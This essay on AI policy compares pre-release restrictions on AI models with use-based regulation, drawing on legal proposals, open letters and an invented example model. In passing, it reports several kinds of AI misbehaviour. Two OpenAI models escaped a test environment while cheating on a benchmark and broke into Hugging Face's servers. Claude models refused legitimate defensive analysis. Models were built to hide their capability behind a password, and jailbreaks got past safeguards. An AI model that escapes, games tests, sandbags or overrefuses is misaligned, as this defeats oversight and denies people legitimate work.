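# Restricting the release of AI models or regulating their use: the arguments, the law and the historical record

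## What rules on release, deployment and use each govern

A *pre-release restriction* requires a developer to get government permission before making an artificial intelligence model available, or blocks the release. *Use-based regulation* sets rules on what people and firms may do with a model once they have it. Governments have mostly relied on use-based regulation. Some people want them to restrict release too, because they expect that certain models will be too dangerous to release at all. Others object that state control over the publication of models would break with how free societies have treated books, software and research.

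People who favor restricting release and people who favor regulating use often misunderstand each other, partly because they use the word "release" for quite different acts.

### Weights, downloads and hosting

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, consists of a very long list of numbers, called *weights*, and a short piece of code. The weights start out random. During training, the developer's computers take a stretch of text, guess the next word by multiplying and adding, compare the guess with the real word, and adjust the weights slightly to make the next guess more accurate. After a vast number of repetitions, the weights hold what the model has learned. Jeremy Howard's *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) prints the first ten weights of Meta's Llama 3 70b, which begin 0.0005, 0.0005, 0.0004. The code that runs them is under 300 lines long.

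Anyone who has the weights, the code and enough computing power can run a copy. The computing power needed varies widely between models. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that Meta's large Llama 3.1 405B needed at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, or about $200,000 of hardware, not counting the servers. A small model derived from the work of the Chinese developer DeepSeek ran on a personal computer. People who don't own the necessary hardware can rent it.

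A developer can keep a model's weights to itself and sell access to the model. Customers type questions into a website, or their software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), and they get answers without receiving the weights. This is a hosted model, such as Anthropic's Claude. The developer can also put the weights online for anyone to download, as DeepSeek did with R1, which makes the model *open-weight*.

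The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency, examined in a 2024 report what changes when a developer publishes a model's weights. Users can retrain the model for purposes its developer never intended, for far less than the original training cost. They can also run it on their own machines, which keeps confidential data with them. The developer can no longer see what they do or take the weights back. A host has much more control because it can monitor requests, limit their number and block a user at any time, as Solaiman and colleagues point out. That control is incomplete, though. NTIA also notes that users of hosted models get round safeguards with "jailbreaks", prompts written to draw out answers that the developer meant to prevent.

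### Partial and staged access

There are several options between keeping a model in the laboratory and letting anyone download it. A developer may use the model only internally or give access to selected partners. In April 2026 Anthropic opened Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong cybersecurity skills, to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations for defensive security work. Gerstenhaber (2026), a vice president at Google, announced that some of them could use it through Google's cloud. A hosted model therefore does not have to run on its developer's own servers.

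A developer can also offer the same weights to different users with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos and Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas, while Mythos is available only to vetted organisations.

Developers can widen access in stages, which gives them and outside testers time to find problems while few people are exposed to them. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 in June 2026 as a preview for around 20 companies whose participation the US government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Less than two weeks later, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reported that the general launch was a day away.

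Developers can share model weights while restricting who gets them or how they are used. *Untangling AI Openness*, a law review article by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, describes how OpenAI has given select research institutes tightly controlled access to weights. It also describes Meta's licence for Llama, which lets anyone download the model but forbids certain uses and requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to negotiate separately. Such a licence relies on the downloader's promise to comply, which NTIA warns can be hard to enforce.

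### What "release" means, and why it matters in a law

People use the word "release" loosely, as accounts of Claude Mythos Preview show. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) treated the April announcement as a release, while the National Association of Manufacturers' *Trump Signs AI Model Executive Order* treated it as a decision to delay one. Official texts use the word loosely too. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2, 2026, developers "release" a model when they give trusted partners access to it. The order also states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of models, but it defines none of those four words.

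Howard proposed stricter definitions in 2024. He uses *release* to mean making a model's weights and code available to someone else, free or for money. He uses *deployment* to mean creating and running a system that uses them, such as ChatGPT, whether for the public or inside the company. By these definitions, OpenAI had released few if any significant language models for many years when Howard wrote, although millions of people were using its products.

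Howard worried that a law could ban the publication of model weights by accident. He found that the June 2024 draft of California's SB 1047 left "release" undefined. If a law does this and requires developers to show that a model is safe before they release it, a company that hosts its model can try to comply by testing the whole system, including the filters and monitoring, and keeping those in place after launch. A company that publishes weights can't run a comparable test, because other people can retrain the model to behave differently. Howard's example is the Chinese model Qwen 2, which answered that Taiwan had never been a country. Outside developers retrained it for roughly 0.03 percent of the original training time, and the new version called Taiwan a sovereign state. If nobody can guarantee what a set of weights will do after such changes, a law that requires this guarantee bans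 publication, even if its sponsors wanted open-weight developers to be able to comply.

Howard proposes regulating deployment but not the release of weights. He argues that a release causes no direct harm and that harm can follow only from deployment. This part of his case is true by definition, because he counts anything anyone does when running the weights as deployment. It leaves open whether the person running them is the best person to regulate. His conclusion about accidental bans also depends on how strict the law is. A duty to *guarantee* safety rules out publication, but a duty to test for a few grave dangers and take reasonable precautions need not, since many models would pass.

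In *The definition of 'Artificial Intelligence' in SB 1047*, Howard (2024) acknowledges that the rules he proposes for systems would stop well-meaning people from causing harm by accident, but not bad actors from causing it on purpose. He presents central control and wide access as a choice that no technical trick can avoid.

From here on, *publication* means making a model's weights available for anyone to download. A *hosted launch* means opening a model to customers while the weights stay on servers the developer controls or rents. *Release* covers both. *Deployment* means running a model inside a service or product that people use, and *use* is whatever those people do with it. Howard's "release" is close to *publication*, but it also includes a private sale of weights to a single buyer.

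### One model from training to use

Take an invented company, Larkfield, and an invented model, Heron.

**Training.** While Larkfield trains Heron, a government can regulate Larkfield and the firms that rent it computers. It could require them to report large training runs, guard the weights against theft, or build in a way to halt the run. Howard thinks the last requirement is unnecessary during training, because weights that aren't connected to anything can't do damage. He makes an exception if the developer connects the model to outside systems while still training it, which he counts as deployment. Larkfield can undo the training by deleting the weights, provided nobody has stolen a copy.

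**Internal use.** Larkfield's engineers now have Heron write code for them. The public has no access, but the model is already in use, and Howard sees no safety reason to treat internal deployment differently from external. Rules would still apply to Larkfield, and could restrict which employees may use Heron or require logs and accident reports. There is a precedent for restricting access within a company. On June 12, 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) the order included the company's own foreign employees. Larkfield can switch Heron off immediately, but any faulty code that Heron has already put into the company's products stays there until someone finds it.

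**Hosted launch.** Paying customers begin using Heron. The government can now regulate Larkfield, its cloud provider, and the businesses that build products on Heron's API. It could demand tests before the launch, identity checks, filters, or records of what customers ask. It could also require permission. A hosted launch can be reversed quickly. Anthropic received its order at 5:21 p.m. and announced the same day that it was disabling both models for every customer, because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable 5 was back online worldwide by July 1.

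The standard matters here as much as in Howard's argument about publication. Anthropic understood the order to rest on a narrow jailbreak of Fable 5, and replied that probably no developer can make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks at present. It wrote that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to force a recall, new launches would essentially stop across the industry. Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, but its reasoning is the same as Howard's, that demanding certainty amounts to a ban at whatever stage a government does it.

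**Publication.** Larkfield posts Heron's weights online. Beforehand, a government could require tests, a licence with conditions, or approval, or it could forbid the posting. Afterwards, Larkfield cannot undo the release. The government can send take-down requests to websites hosting the file, but this does little about copies people have already downloaded. The French company Mistral published its Mixtral 8x7b through BitTorrent, a network in which users pass files directly to one another and no single party is in charge. Regulators can do a little more about very large models because, as NTIA observes, people tend to run them in commercial data centres.

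**Use by a hospital.** A hospital downloads Heron to help its doctors with diagnoses and runs it on its own machines so that patient records never leave the building. This is realistic, since Nobel and colleagues cite research in which Llama 3.1 matched leading proprietary models on complex cases from a Boston teaching hospital. The government can regulate the hospital and whoever built the diagnostic software. It could require trials of the finished system, a doctor's review of each suggestion, and a way for patients to appeal. Testing the finished system makes sense because two systems with identical weights can behave very differently once developers wrap different software around them, as the same article explains. The hospital can withdraw the tool at any time, but it may not be able to repair the harm from a missed diagnosis.

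**Use by a fraudster.** Someone else downloads Heron and has it write convincing emails from a bank. This too has a real counterpart: WormGPT, a tool for phishing and malware that criminals built on the open-weight model GPT-J. The person to regulate is the fraudster, whose conduct is already a crime. The White House order of June 2026 tells prosecutors to prioritize enforcing existing statutes on identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud where someone uses AI to break into computers. A fraudster who only writes emails falls outside that priority, but the wire-fraud statute still applies. The fraudster is hard to find, however. If they had used the hosted Heron, Larkfield might have noticed the pattern and closed the account. With a private copy there is no account to close, the police get involved only after the money has gone, and convicting one fraudster doesn't stop others from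 using their own copies.

Use-based rules bind the hospital much more tightly than the fraudster, because the hospital is easy to find and has a reputation to protect. A rule restricting publication would affect both, denying Heron to the hospital in order to keep it from the fraudster.

### The borderline case

A ban on launching a hosted model does not fit neatly into either category. It applies before release, like a rule requiring approval for publication, but it stops a service. Under such a ban, Larkfield could not open Heron to customers, though the launch would not have made any file public.

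Both of the US government's best-known interventions of June 2026 concerned hosted models. The order to Anthropic came after Fable 5 had launched, so it was closer to a product recall. Its exact terms are known mainly through the company, since the government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* appeared. The government acted earlier with GPT-5.6, asking OpenAI to limit the model to approved partners before any wider launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first such request to an American company. OpenAI confirmed that it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request, but a White House official insisted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted". That may be right in law, but OpenAI still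 delayed the wider launch.

The arguments about publication apply only partly to such cases. Much of the reason for acting early is that nobody can undo publication, whereas a government can halt a hosted service in an afternoon, though a dangerous one may do its damage first. Suspending a service is also a less obvious example of the state stopping people from publishing, which is much of the reason for holding back.

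The opponents fear *prior restraint*, which in law means blocking publication in advance. Punishment after publication, such as damages for libel, leaves people free to publish but makes them liable for the result.

The question is whether governments should be able to stop the release of an AI model, especially its publication, or should regulate only the people who run and use it.

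## The case for regulating use and leaving publication free

Most people who want governments to leave publication alone accept that criminals will misuse AI, but argue that a rule about the model restricts the wrong person and that a state able to forbid publication would itself be dangerous. Howard (2023) set out most of the case in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He was responding to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that proposed safety standards for the most capable models and raised the possibility of licensing their development. Many of its authors had connections to OpenAI and Google.

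### A tool with no fixed purpose

Howard compares a model to a computer or a pen. All three have countless uses, and nobody can guarantee that a pen will never be used to write a blackmail note. A developer who had to guarantee that a model would never be misused would have to withhold it and offer the public only a narrow, supervised service built on it.

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, reaches a similar conclusion by considering the limits of testing. Stoica (2026) argues in *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* that a regulator relying on tests before release would have to foresee every harmful task, tool and context, including tools not yet invented at the time of the test. He compares models with people, since everyone is capable of crime but we punish the act instead of locking everybody up.

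The comparison supports less than his title suggests. Driving and medicine, two of the activities he offers as models for AI rules, require a licence before anyone starts, and he accepts testing before release as a "baseline". But a doctor needs a licence only to practise medicine, not to have medical knowledge. The analogy therefore supports checking people before they use AI for something consequential much more than it supports checking a model before its release.

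Harm also depends on facts that the model lacks. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of a phishing attack. The attacker scans social media for employees who have posted personal details, sends each a tailored email and then exploits the accounts with stolen passwords. They call none of these steps inherently malicious. The last one seems malicious, but the email is a fair example. A model asked for a persuasive message cannot tell marketing from fraud, so it must either refuse honest customers or help thieves as well. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences belong in spam filters, browsers and operating systems, which already stop phishing emails that people write by hand. They still want developers to train models to refuse harmful requests, because refusals slow down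 casual offenders.

Phishing is a convenient example for this argument because the criminal's request looks just like an honest one. A request for help making a nerve agent reveals far more about its purpose. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied to an earlier version of the argument that some safety measures belong at the model level, and that choosing the right level for each takes skill. That seems right, and it limits the argument to the large class of harms where the request doesn't reveal its purpose.

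### Who gets the full model

Howard's most ambitious argument is that licensing AI models could dangerously concentrate power. If AI stalls, licensing would be unnecessary and would give some firms a protected market, which he calls a shame but bearable. If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, anyone with the weights could retrain the model, study how it works and use it to build the next one, while everyone else would get only the supervised service. Ambitious people would do whatever it took to join the first group. They could pay to train their own model, steal a copy, or get appointed to the board that grants licences, which Howard calls "potentially the most powerful group in the world". He expects power gaps of that size to end in subjection or violence.

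A more modest version of the argument is that compliance is harder for companies that publish weights. A company that hosts its model controls who uses it, so it can more easily satisfy licensing rules, export controls and vague liability standards, as AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* points out. Howard, quoted in Willison (2024), argues that if the makers of general-purpose tools are liable for every misuse, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams can make them. In *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), Kristian Stout, who writes on law and economics, expects a ban on open-weight models to give a few American firms legal protection from competition and reduce the pressure on them to fix their own security.

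These worries became more concrete in June 2026. Within two weeks, both the US government and Anthropic showed that they could restrict what others do with frontier models. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* reported that businesses and states were speeding up their search for AI that nobody else could shut off. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, complained that there were no rules at all on how a model could be turned off. A legislature could address his complaint by writing such rules, with deadlines and appeals, but that would not address Howard's objection to anyone holding the power at all.

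Howard's premise also supports an argument against publication. If full access to a model confers enormous power, publication gives that power to murderers as well. Howard answers that most people are not murderers, and that society is safest when its many experts can use the same models to find and counter threats. Whether that is true depends on how much damage a few attackers can do before defenders respond. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge the risk more openly. They write that promoting open models helps to govern AI if it develops like earlier technologies, but risks "unleashing out-of-control superintelligence" if it doesn't. They recommend promoting open models cautiously for now and staying ready to change course.

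### Defenders who cannot wait for permission

In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the production servers of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that the models were trying to cheat on a benchmark. Hugging Face first used Claude Opus and Fable to investigate the break-in, but both refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analyzing an exploit like launching one. The company finished the analysis with a version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, according to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026).

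The incident is a strong example for supporters of open weights, because the attack came from closed models and Hugging Face used an open one to defend itself. But Hugging Face needed a capable model that would not refuse, and a hosted model with looser safeguards for vetted customers, like Mythos, might also have worked. A defender who has the weights still has an advantage, because they don't have to persuade a vendor of anything during an attack.

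Stout argues that billions of devices cannot depend on a $200-a-month subscription for security, whereas a free model running locally might check them for phishing or suspicious logs. Narayanan and Kapoor add that if only a few companies are allowed to work on the best models, only their staff will have the deep access that safety research requires. OpenAI and Anthropic have used much the same reasoning. Howard notes that both say they build powerful models partly because they think understanding the risks requires access to the best ones.

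### The historical argument

Howard uses "Dislightenment" in his title to mean a reversal of the Enlightenment. He writes that for most of history, societies sought safety by reserving education, power and dangerous tools for an elite. Some then tried trusting everyone with schooling, the vote and technology, and he says the results proved the pessimists wrong. He quotes the policy analysts Patrick Grady and Daniel Castro, who say that fear of the printing press, the phonograph and the cinema rose, peaked and faded, and that policymakers of the time were unlikely to do much to restrict these technologies.

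On this view, requiring permission to publish weights would resemble the licensing of the press, under which a printer needed an official's approval before publishing a book. Some people who want restrictions accept part of this comparison. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), which sets out a legal framework for constraining dangerous AI, classes limits on open release as an "administrative prior restraint". Whether the US Constitution protects weights as speech is a separate question.

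Others who hold this view cite the history of software. Muffett, in *"Securing Model Weights" considered pointless*, recalls failed attempts to control the source code of the Unix operating system, cryptography, and copied music and films. A second essay by Kapoor and Narayanan, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), describes the US government's attempt to restrict encryption, which included a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. The essay also mentions a counterexample, in which Americans accepted more government surveillance after terrorists began using dynamite.

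### The letter of July 24, 2026

The position gained powerful supporters in the summer of 2026. On July 16 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi K3, among the most capable models in the world, and Washington began to debate restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Eight days later 25 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation, signed Nvidia's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted it in his first post on X (Lichtenberg, *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*, 2026). By early August the letter had 235 signatories (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026).

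The letter compares the choice about AI with the choice about software in the 1980s, when open-source pioneers challenged the belief that progress required tight control over code. It argues that open weights lower costs, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. It also argues that a few closed models would be "single points of failure", with faults that outsiders could not detect. The signatories want the government to help startups get computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defend distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The White House had accused Moonshot of using distillation to copy an American model.

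The letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them on release and modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. But it argues that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable strength. This is a reason to make sure defenders have good models, but it doesn't establish that every model should be public from its first day. The word "premature" also leaves room for restrictions later.

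Many signatories stood to gain from open models. Nvidia sells chips, and every popular open model creates customers for them. It planned to spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models, according to the Chinese business journalist 吕 (2026), in *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？*. The article also explains that free models let Meta undercut rivals' subscriptions, and that the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator back startups that could never afford to train a large model themselves. Some of the individual authors have similar ties. Stoica co-founded two of the signatories, Databricks and Arena, and Kapoor is a senior fellow at a third, Mozilla.

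Closed developers also have a commercial interest, since restrictions on free competitors would protect their prices. But inferring a company's position from its financial interests is unreliable. 吕 read OpenAI's absence from the first list of signatories as a defence of its commercial advantage, but OpenAI signed that same weekend, as did Google. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a later copy of the letter, lists both, along with Amazon. Anthropic did not sign. In its own statement, quoted by Willison, it warned of cyber and biological attacks but said it had never advocated a ban on open weights.

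### Resilience as the alternative

If governments leave publication alone, they need another way to limit the damage from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor propose *resilience*, the capacity of a system to withstand harm and recover from it. They contrast it with *nonproliferation*, which tries to limit how many people can get powerful AI. Nonproliferation depends on a single barrier, so there is no other defence if someone leaks the weights or finds a cheaper way to train a model. Resilience spreads defences across society, at the points an attack has to pass through.

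To make a biological weapon, for example, an attacker needs materials, access to equipment and practical skill. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials and pay trusted experts to look for gaps. These measures work whether the attacker learned the method from a chatbot or a library. For computer security, they want AI-assisted testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, and rewards for people who report flaws. *Fuzzers*, programs that feed software malformed input until it fails, are a precedent. They have been far better than people at finding certain flaws for years, and they became a standard tool of defence even though anyone could download them.

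Their second essay also offers a test for government action. An intervention is more "extraordinary", and needs a stronger justification, if it responds to harm that hasn't happened yet, burdens people who didn't cause the harm, or bypasses the normal process of lawmaking. A sudden executive order against publication would meet all three conditions. An act of Congress would not meet the third, so the test depends partly on how a government acts.

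The paper concedes that an attacker, unlike a hospital, can use a new model without months of training and procurement. It also accepts that restricting access might help in the short run, and that evaluations before release could give defenders time to prepare. It admits that the US government has done little to build resilience, because doing so requires many agencies to legislate, spend and cooperate. I find this the weakest part of the paper's case as a guide to the next few years, because most of the defences that are supposed to make publication tolerable do not exist yet.

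### What use-based rules would require of a hospital

Rules on use already exist. *Why the DEFIANCE Act and FTC Ban on Fake Product Reviews* points out that the US Federal Trade Commission's ban on fake product reviews does not target the makers of foundation models. HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, predates the widespread use of algorithms in medicine but still applies to AI tools that handle patient data, according to Tech Policy Press' *The US Must Prioritize Use Case AI Regulation*.

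The hospital that downloaded Heron might want the model for three jobs: copying scanned forms into patient records, suggesting diagnoses, and adjusting the pumps that deliver drugs. A law that labelled all of healthcare "high-risk" would treat these jobs alike. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that labelling a whole field this way may be a category error, because tasks within one field can differ more in risk than the fields differ from each other. Stoica would scale the duties to a system's impact, its autonomy and the number of people exposed to it.

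Privacy law and ordinary accuracy checks might be enough for the forms. For diagnosis, the company that built the software around Heron would have to show that the finished product works for its stated purpose. The EU's AI Act takes this approach with high-risk systems, requiring developers to document accuracy, robustness and data handling before the product enters the market. The hospital would have to put a doctor in charge of the decision and record the cases where the software was wrong.

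The pumps need the strictest rules, since Heron would be acting on patients directly. Howard proposes that anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure should have to disclose it, and that some connections should require safety checks and audits in advance. Under such a rule, the hospital could not switch the system on until an auditor had approved it. Use-based regulation can therefore include a permit, but the permit would cover only that hospital's connection of Heron to its pumps.

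In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration could review the diagnostic software and the pump controller as medical devices, the health department would enforce HIPAA, and injured patients could sue. Stoica would add continuous independent assessment after launch, with legal protection for firms that report incidents and fix them quickly. Larkfield, which trained Heron, would have few duties. Howard suggests that developers could be required to disclose how they built a model, much as food companies print nutrition labels, and Narayanan and Kapoor also support transparency requirements.

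This division of labour has a drawback. If Heron itself confuses two drugs with similar names, every hospital that uses it may have to discover the fault separately. Shared incident reports would help, but Larkfield could not push a correction to copies it doesn't control.

### The criminal with a private copy

The main objection to relying on use-based rules is that they bind the people least likely to do deliberate harm. A fraudster running Heron at home, for example, would ignore a duty to register or keep logs.

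Part of the reply relies on criminal law. The investment firm a16z, which signed the July letter, notes in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* that the law punishes someone who attacks another person with a hammer without regulating how companies make hammers. This establishes who is guilty when someone misuses a model, but doesn't explain how to find that person.

Even an anonymous criminal usually has to deal with firms that regulators can find. A fraudster needs a bank or payment company to collect the money. Someone who wants to run a very large model but doesn't own the chips has to rent them from a cloud provider. A person selling an app that makes fake nude pictures needs an app store or a web host. A government can require these businesses to identify customers, act on complaints and cut off offenders without restricting publication.

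Stout makes this argument about companies that sell access to models. They can see new accounts, payments, attempts to disguise a location and patterns of questions long before a regulator can. But he also cites evidence of how much they miss. Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese laboratories had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The companies cannot monitor private copies at all.

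These controls therefore work best against crimes, such as fraud, that need customers, payments or rented computers and that criminals repeat often enough to leave a trail. They do much less to stop someone who runs a smaller model on a personal computer and wants destruction instead of money. The remaining obstacles are the ones that resilience is supposed to supply, such as a DNA supplier that refuses the order or a hospital that has already patched its software. If a single success could kill thousands of people, prosecution afterwards cannot replace those obstacles, and the case for free publication depends on their being in place before the model is published.

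## The case for letting governments block a release

People who favour letting governments block a release doubt that society's other defences will be ready when a model first makes them necessary. They broadly agree on why a government should act early but disagree on what should happen when nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous.

Under *approval regulation*, a developer may not release a model until an authority has found it safe enough. Mark and Scher argue that the most capable models should be released only when the government "can assure the public that they are aligned and safe", where *aligned* roughly means pursuing the goals people intend. They examine approval mainly as a legal design and don't rank it above other policies. *Frontier AI Regulation*, the 2023 white paper that Howard was answering, was an early statement of the idea.

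Under *conditional restriction*, a developer may release a model unless testing shows it to be dangerous. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a version of this in June 2026. It is easy to confuse with requiring government approval before release, because supporters of both positions compare AI with aircraft. Amodei uses the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as his example in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, but the FAA must certify an airliner's design before the plane carries passengers, and Anthropic's detailed proposal requires no such certificate.

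### Why act before a release

Publication is irreversible, and a published model's safeguards may not last. An attacker can remove them, and Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) add in *Beyond the Binary* that a well-meaning user who retrains the model for an ordinary task can weaken them without noticing.

Punishment afterwards also works badly when the harm is very large. A company that expects to pay for any damage has a reason to be careful, but it can't pay more than it owns. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024), a detailed design for approval regulation, cites the law professor Gabriel Weil on harms so large that compensation would bankrupt the company responsible. Victims would also have to prove negligence, which is hard when nobody fully understands how the models work and the developer can show that it followed normal industry practice.

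The developer is the last party that can prevent the harm for everyone at once. Salvador adds that rules on finished products would not cover a model that someone steals from the laboratory or that the developer runs secretly for its own purposes.

Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a DNA supplier can still refuse an order after a model is public, so the developer isn't literally the last barrier. But Amodei, in a July 2026 statement for Anthropic on open weights, worries that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while building a defence would take years even in the best case. He rejects the assumption in Nvidia's open letter that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, and wants testing before release to settle such questions. Testing can settle only part of this question, because it can measure how much a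 model helps an attacker but not how fast hospitals and vaccine factories would respond.

None of this shows that any existing model is too dangerous to publish. Özcan and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that nobody had yet seen catastrophic misuse of an open-weight model, but they warned against treating that as evidence of safety, since later models will be more capable. The warning is fair, but it would apply to every new model, so it is a much better argument for testing than for a ban.

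### An approval scheme, step by step

Salvador adapts the FAA's process for certifying aircraft designs and imagines a Federal AI Administration inside the US Department of Energy. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, wants to train Heron and publish its weights.

Larkfield needs approval if it plans a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations (individual additions and multiplications). No model was known to have exceeded that threshold when Salvador wrote. A developer can estimate the figure in advance, and spending on that scale is hard to hide. But the threshold becomes outdated because, by an estimate Salvador cites, the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Six halvings in four years would reduce it by a factor of 64, so a model as capable as one that took 10²⁶ operations in 2024 would take about 1.6 × 10²⁴ in 2028 and fall outside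 the rules entirely. The agency could lower the threshold to cover such a model, but would then have to supervise firms with only a few chips.

Salvador calls the objection that only large companies can afford approval a "shallow" problem, meaning one with a ready solution, because few firms train models large enough to need approval and the agency could subsidise newcomers. He calls the ageing threshold a "deep" problem. But if the agency keeps lowering the threshold to catch dangerous models, small firms will need approval too, and its cost will no longer be a shallow problem.

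Before training, Larkfield would have to describe Heron's design and data, predict its abilities at several points during training, and show that its safety measures and data centres were adequate. The agency would use these predictions to set the level of security. If Heron matched the best existing models only a third of the way through training, and Larkfield expected it to improve much further, the agency could order a pause. Salvador wants control this early because a thief could take the finished weights before anyone had decided whether to release them.

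While Heron was in training, the agency would list requirements that together should establish that the model was ready. Larkfield would plan experiments for each requirement and run them on the finished model. The agency would have full access to Heron and repeat a sample of the experiments itself.

Salvador would have testers retrain any model whose weights will be public, since users will be able to do the same. This partly answers Howard's complaint that nobody can guarantee what weights will do after other people change them. Testers don't have to predict every change if they can try the worst ones and see what the altered model can do, though they may still miss a technique that someone invents later.

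The weak point is the list of requirements. Aviation regulators can require a twin-engine plane to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 percent after take-off because engineers have learned from decades of flights and accidents. Nobody has comparable experience with AI. Salvador expects that regulators could overlook kinds of harm that have never happened, or approve several small weaknesses that become dangerous in combination. Larkfield could also cheat by making Heron appear less capable to the agency than it would be after release, since researchers have already built models that imitate a weaker model until someone enters a password.

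Salvador considers both writing the requirements and testing against them deep problems, and he urges governments, companies and researchers to improve testing before anyone relies on approval. Although he favours the system, his assessment supports the objection that the tests are unreliable.

A board of independent machine-learning experts, agency officials and consultants would decide. If the board couldn't verify that Heron met a requirement, it could ask for more evidence or reject Heron in its present form. Larkfield could then alter the model and repeat many of the tests, or propose a narrower release, such as a hosted launch. If Heron passed, Larkfield would get a document listing the permitted ways to release it, and releasing it any other way would be illegal. The agency could later revoke its approval.

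Salvador would have the agency and Larkfield start negotiating a timetable before training, and Larkfield might get its certificate late if it missed a milestone. A deadline for the agency matters at least as much, and a legislature would have to decide what happens if the agency misses it. Approval by default would let dangerous models through when the agency is overworked, while refusal by default would let the agency block a model by doing nothing.

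Salvador tries to reduce delay by planning the tests during the months of training and checking results as they arrive. He still calls delay a deep problem, because no developer's lead in AI lasts longer than about a year. Mark and Scher also warn that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for AI. This objection also remains, and greater efficiency can't remove it completely, because the scheme is meant to make developers test more than they would choose to.

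Mark and Scher propose four safeguards for appeals, drawn from free-speech cases: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to the courts, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. The last is hard to reconcile with approval regulation, which requires Larkfield to prove to the board that Heron is safe. If Larkfield sues, the government has to defend its refusal. A court might let the government do so by showing that Larkfield's evidence fell short. But if the court required proof that Heron was dangerous, any developer willing to sue could turn approval regulation into conditional restriction.

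### Releasing a model unless a test finds danger

Anthropic used to ask mainly for transparency laws. Amodei says that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have created paperwork without addressing the real dangers. He now considers transparency insufficient, mainly because Claude Mythos Preview showed how much damage a frontier model could do to computer security. He wants mandatory outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

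The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) proposes rules for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would publish test results when they launched a significantly more capable model, and a report on their overall risks every six months. An independent evaluator would examine the models and publish a review of the latest risk report.

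A government agency could then act in four situations:

- The developer has not completed or published the required documents or evaluation.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The developer's risk assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards in place.

The agency could seek fines or a ban on further launches until the developer had fixed the problem. In extreme cases it could also seek limits on models already in use. Eight days earlier, OpenAI had published a weaker proposal in which the evaluator could not block a launch, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

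A power to block launches invites political favouritism. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* describes an order of June 2026 as the administration's first restricting access to a company's model. That order gave developers a reason to worry about how officials might use such a power. Anthropic's framework suggests several protections. The agency holding the power might have to sue instead of imposing penalties itself. It could not act on its own opinion of the risk, and it would have to treat equally capable models alike. Developers could challenge its actions in court through a fast-track procedure. If a catastrophe seemed imminent, the agency could impose a temporary restriction that would lapse unless a court upheld it.

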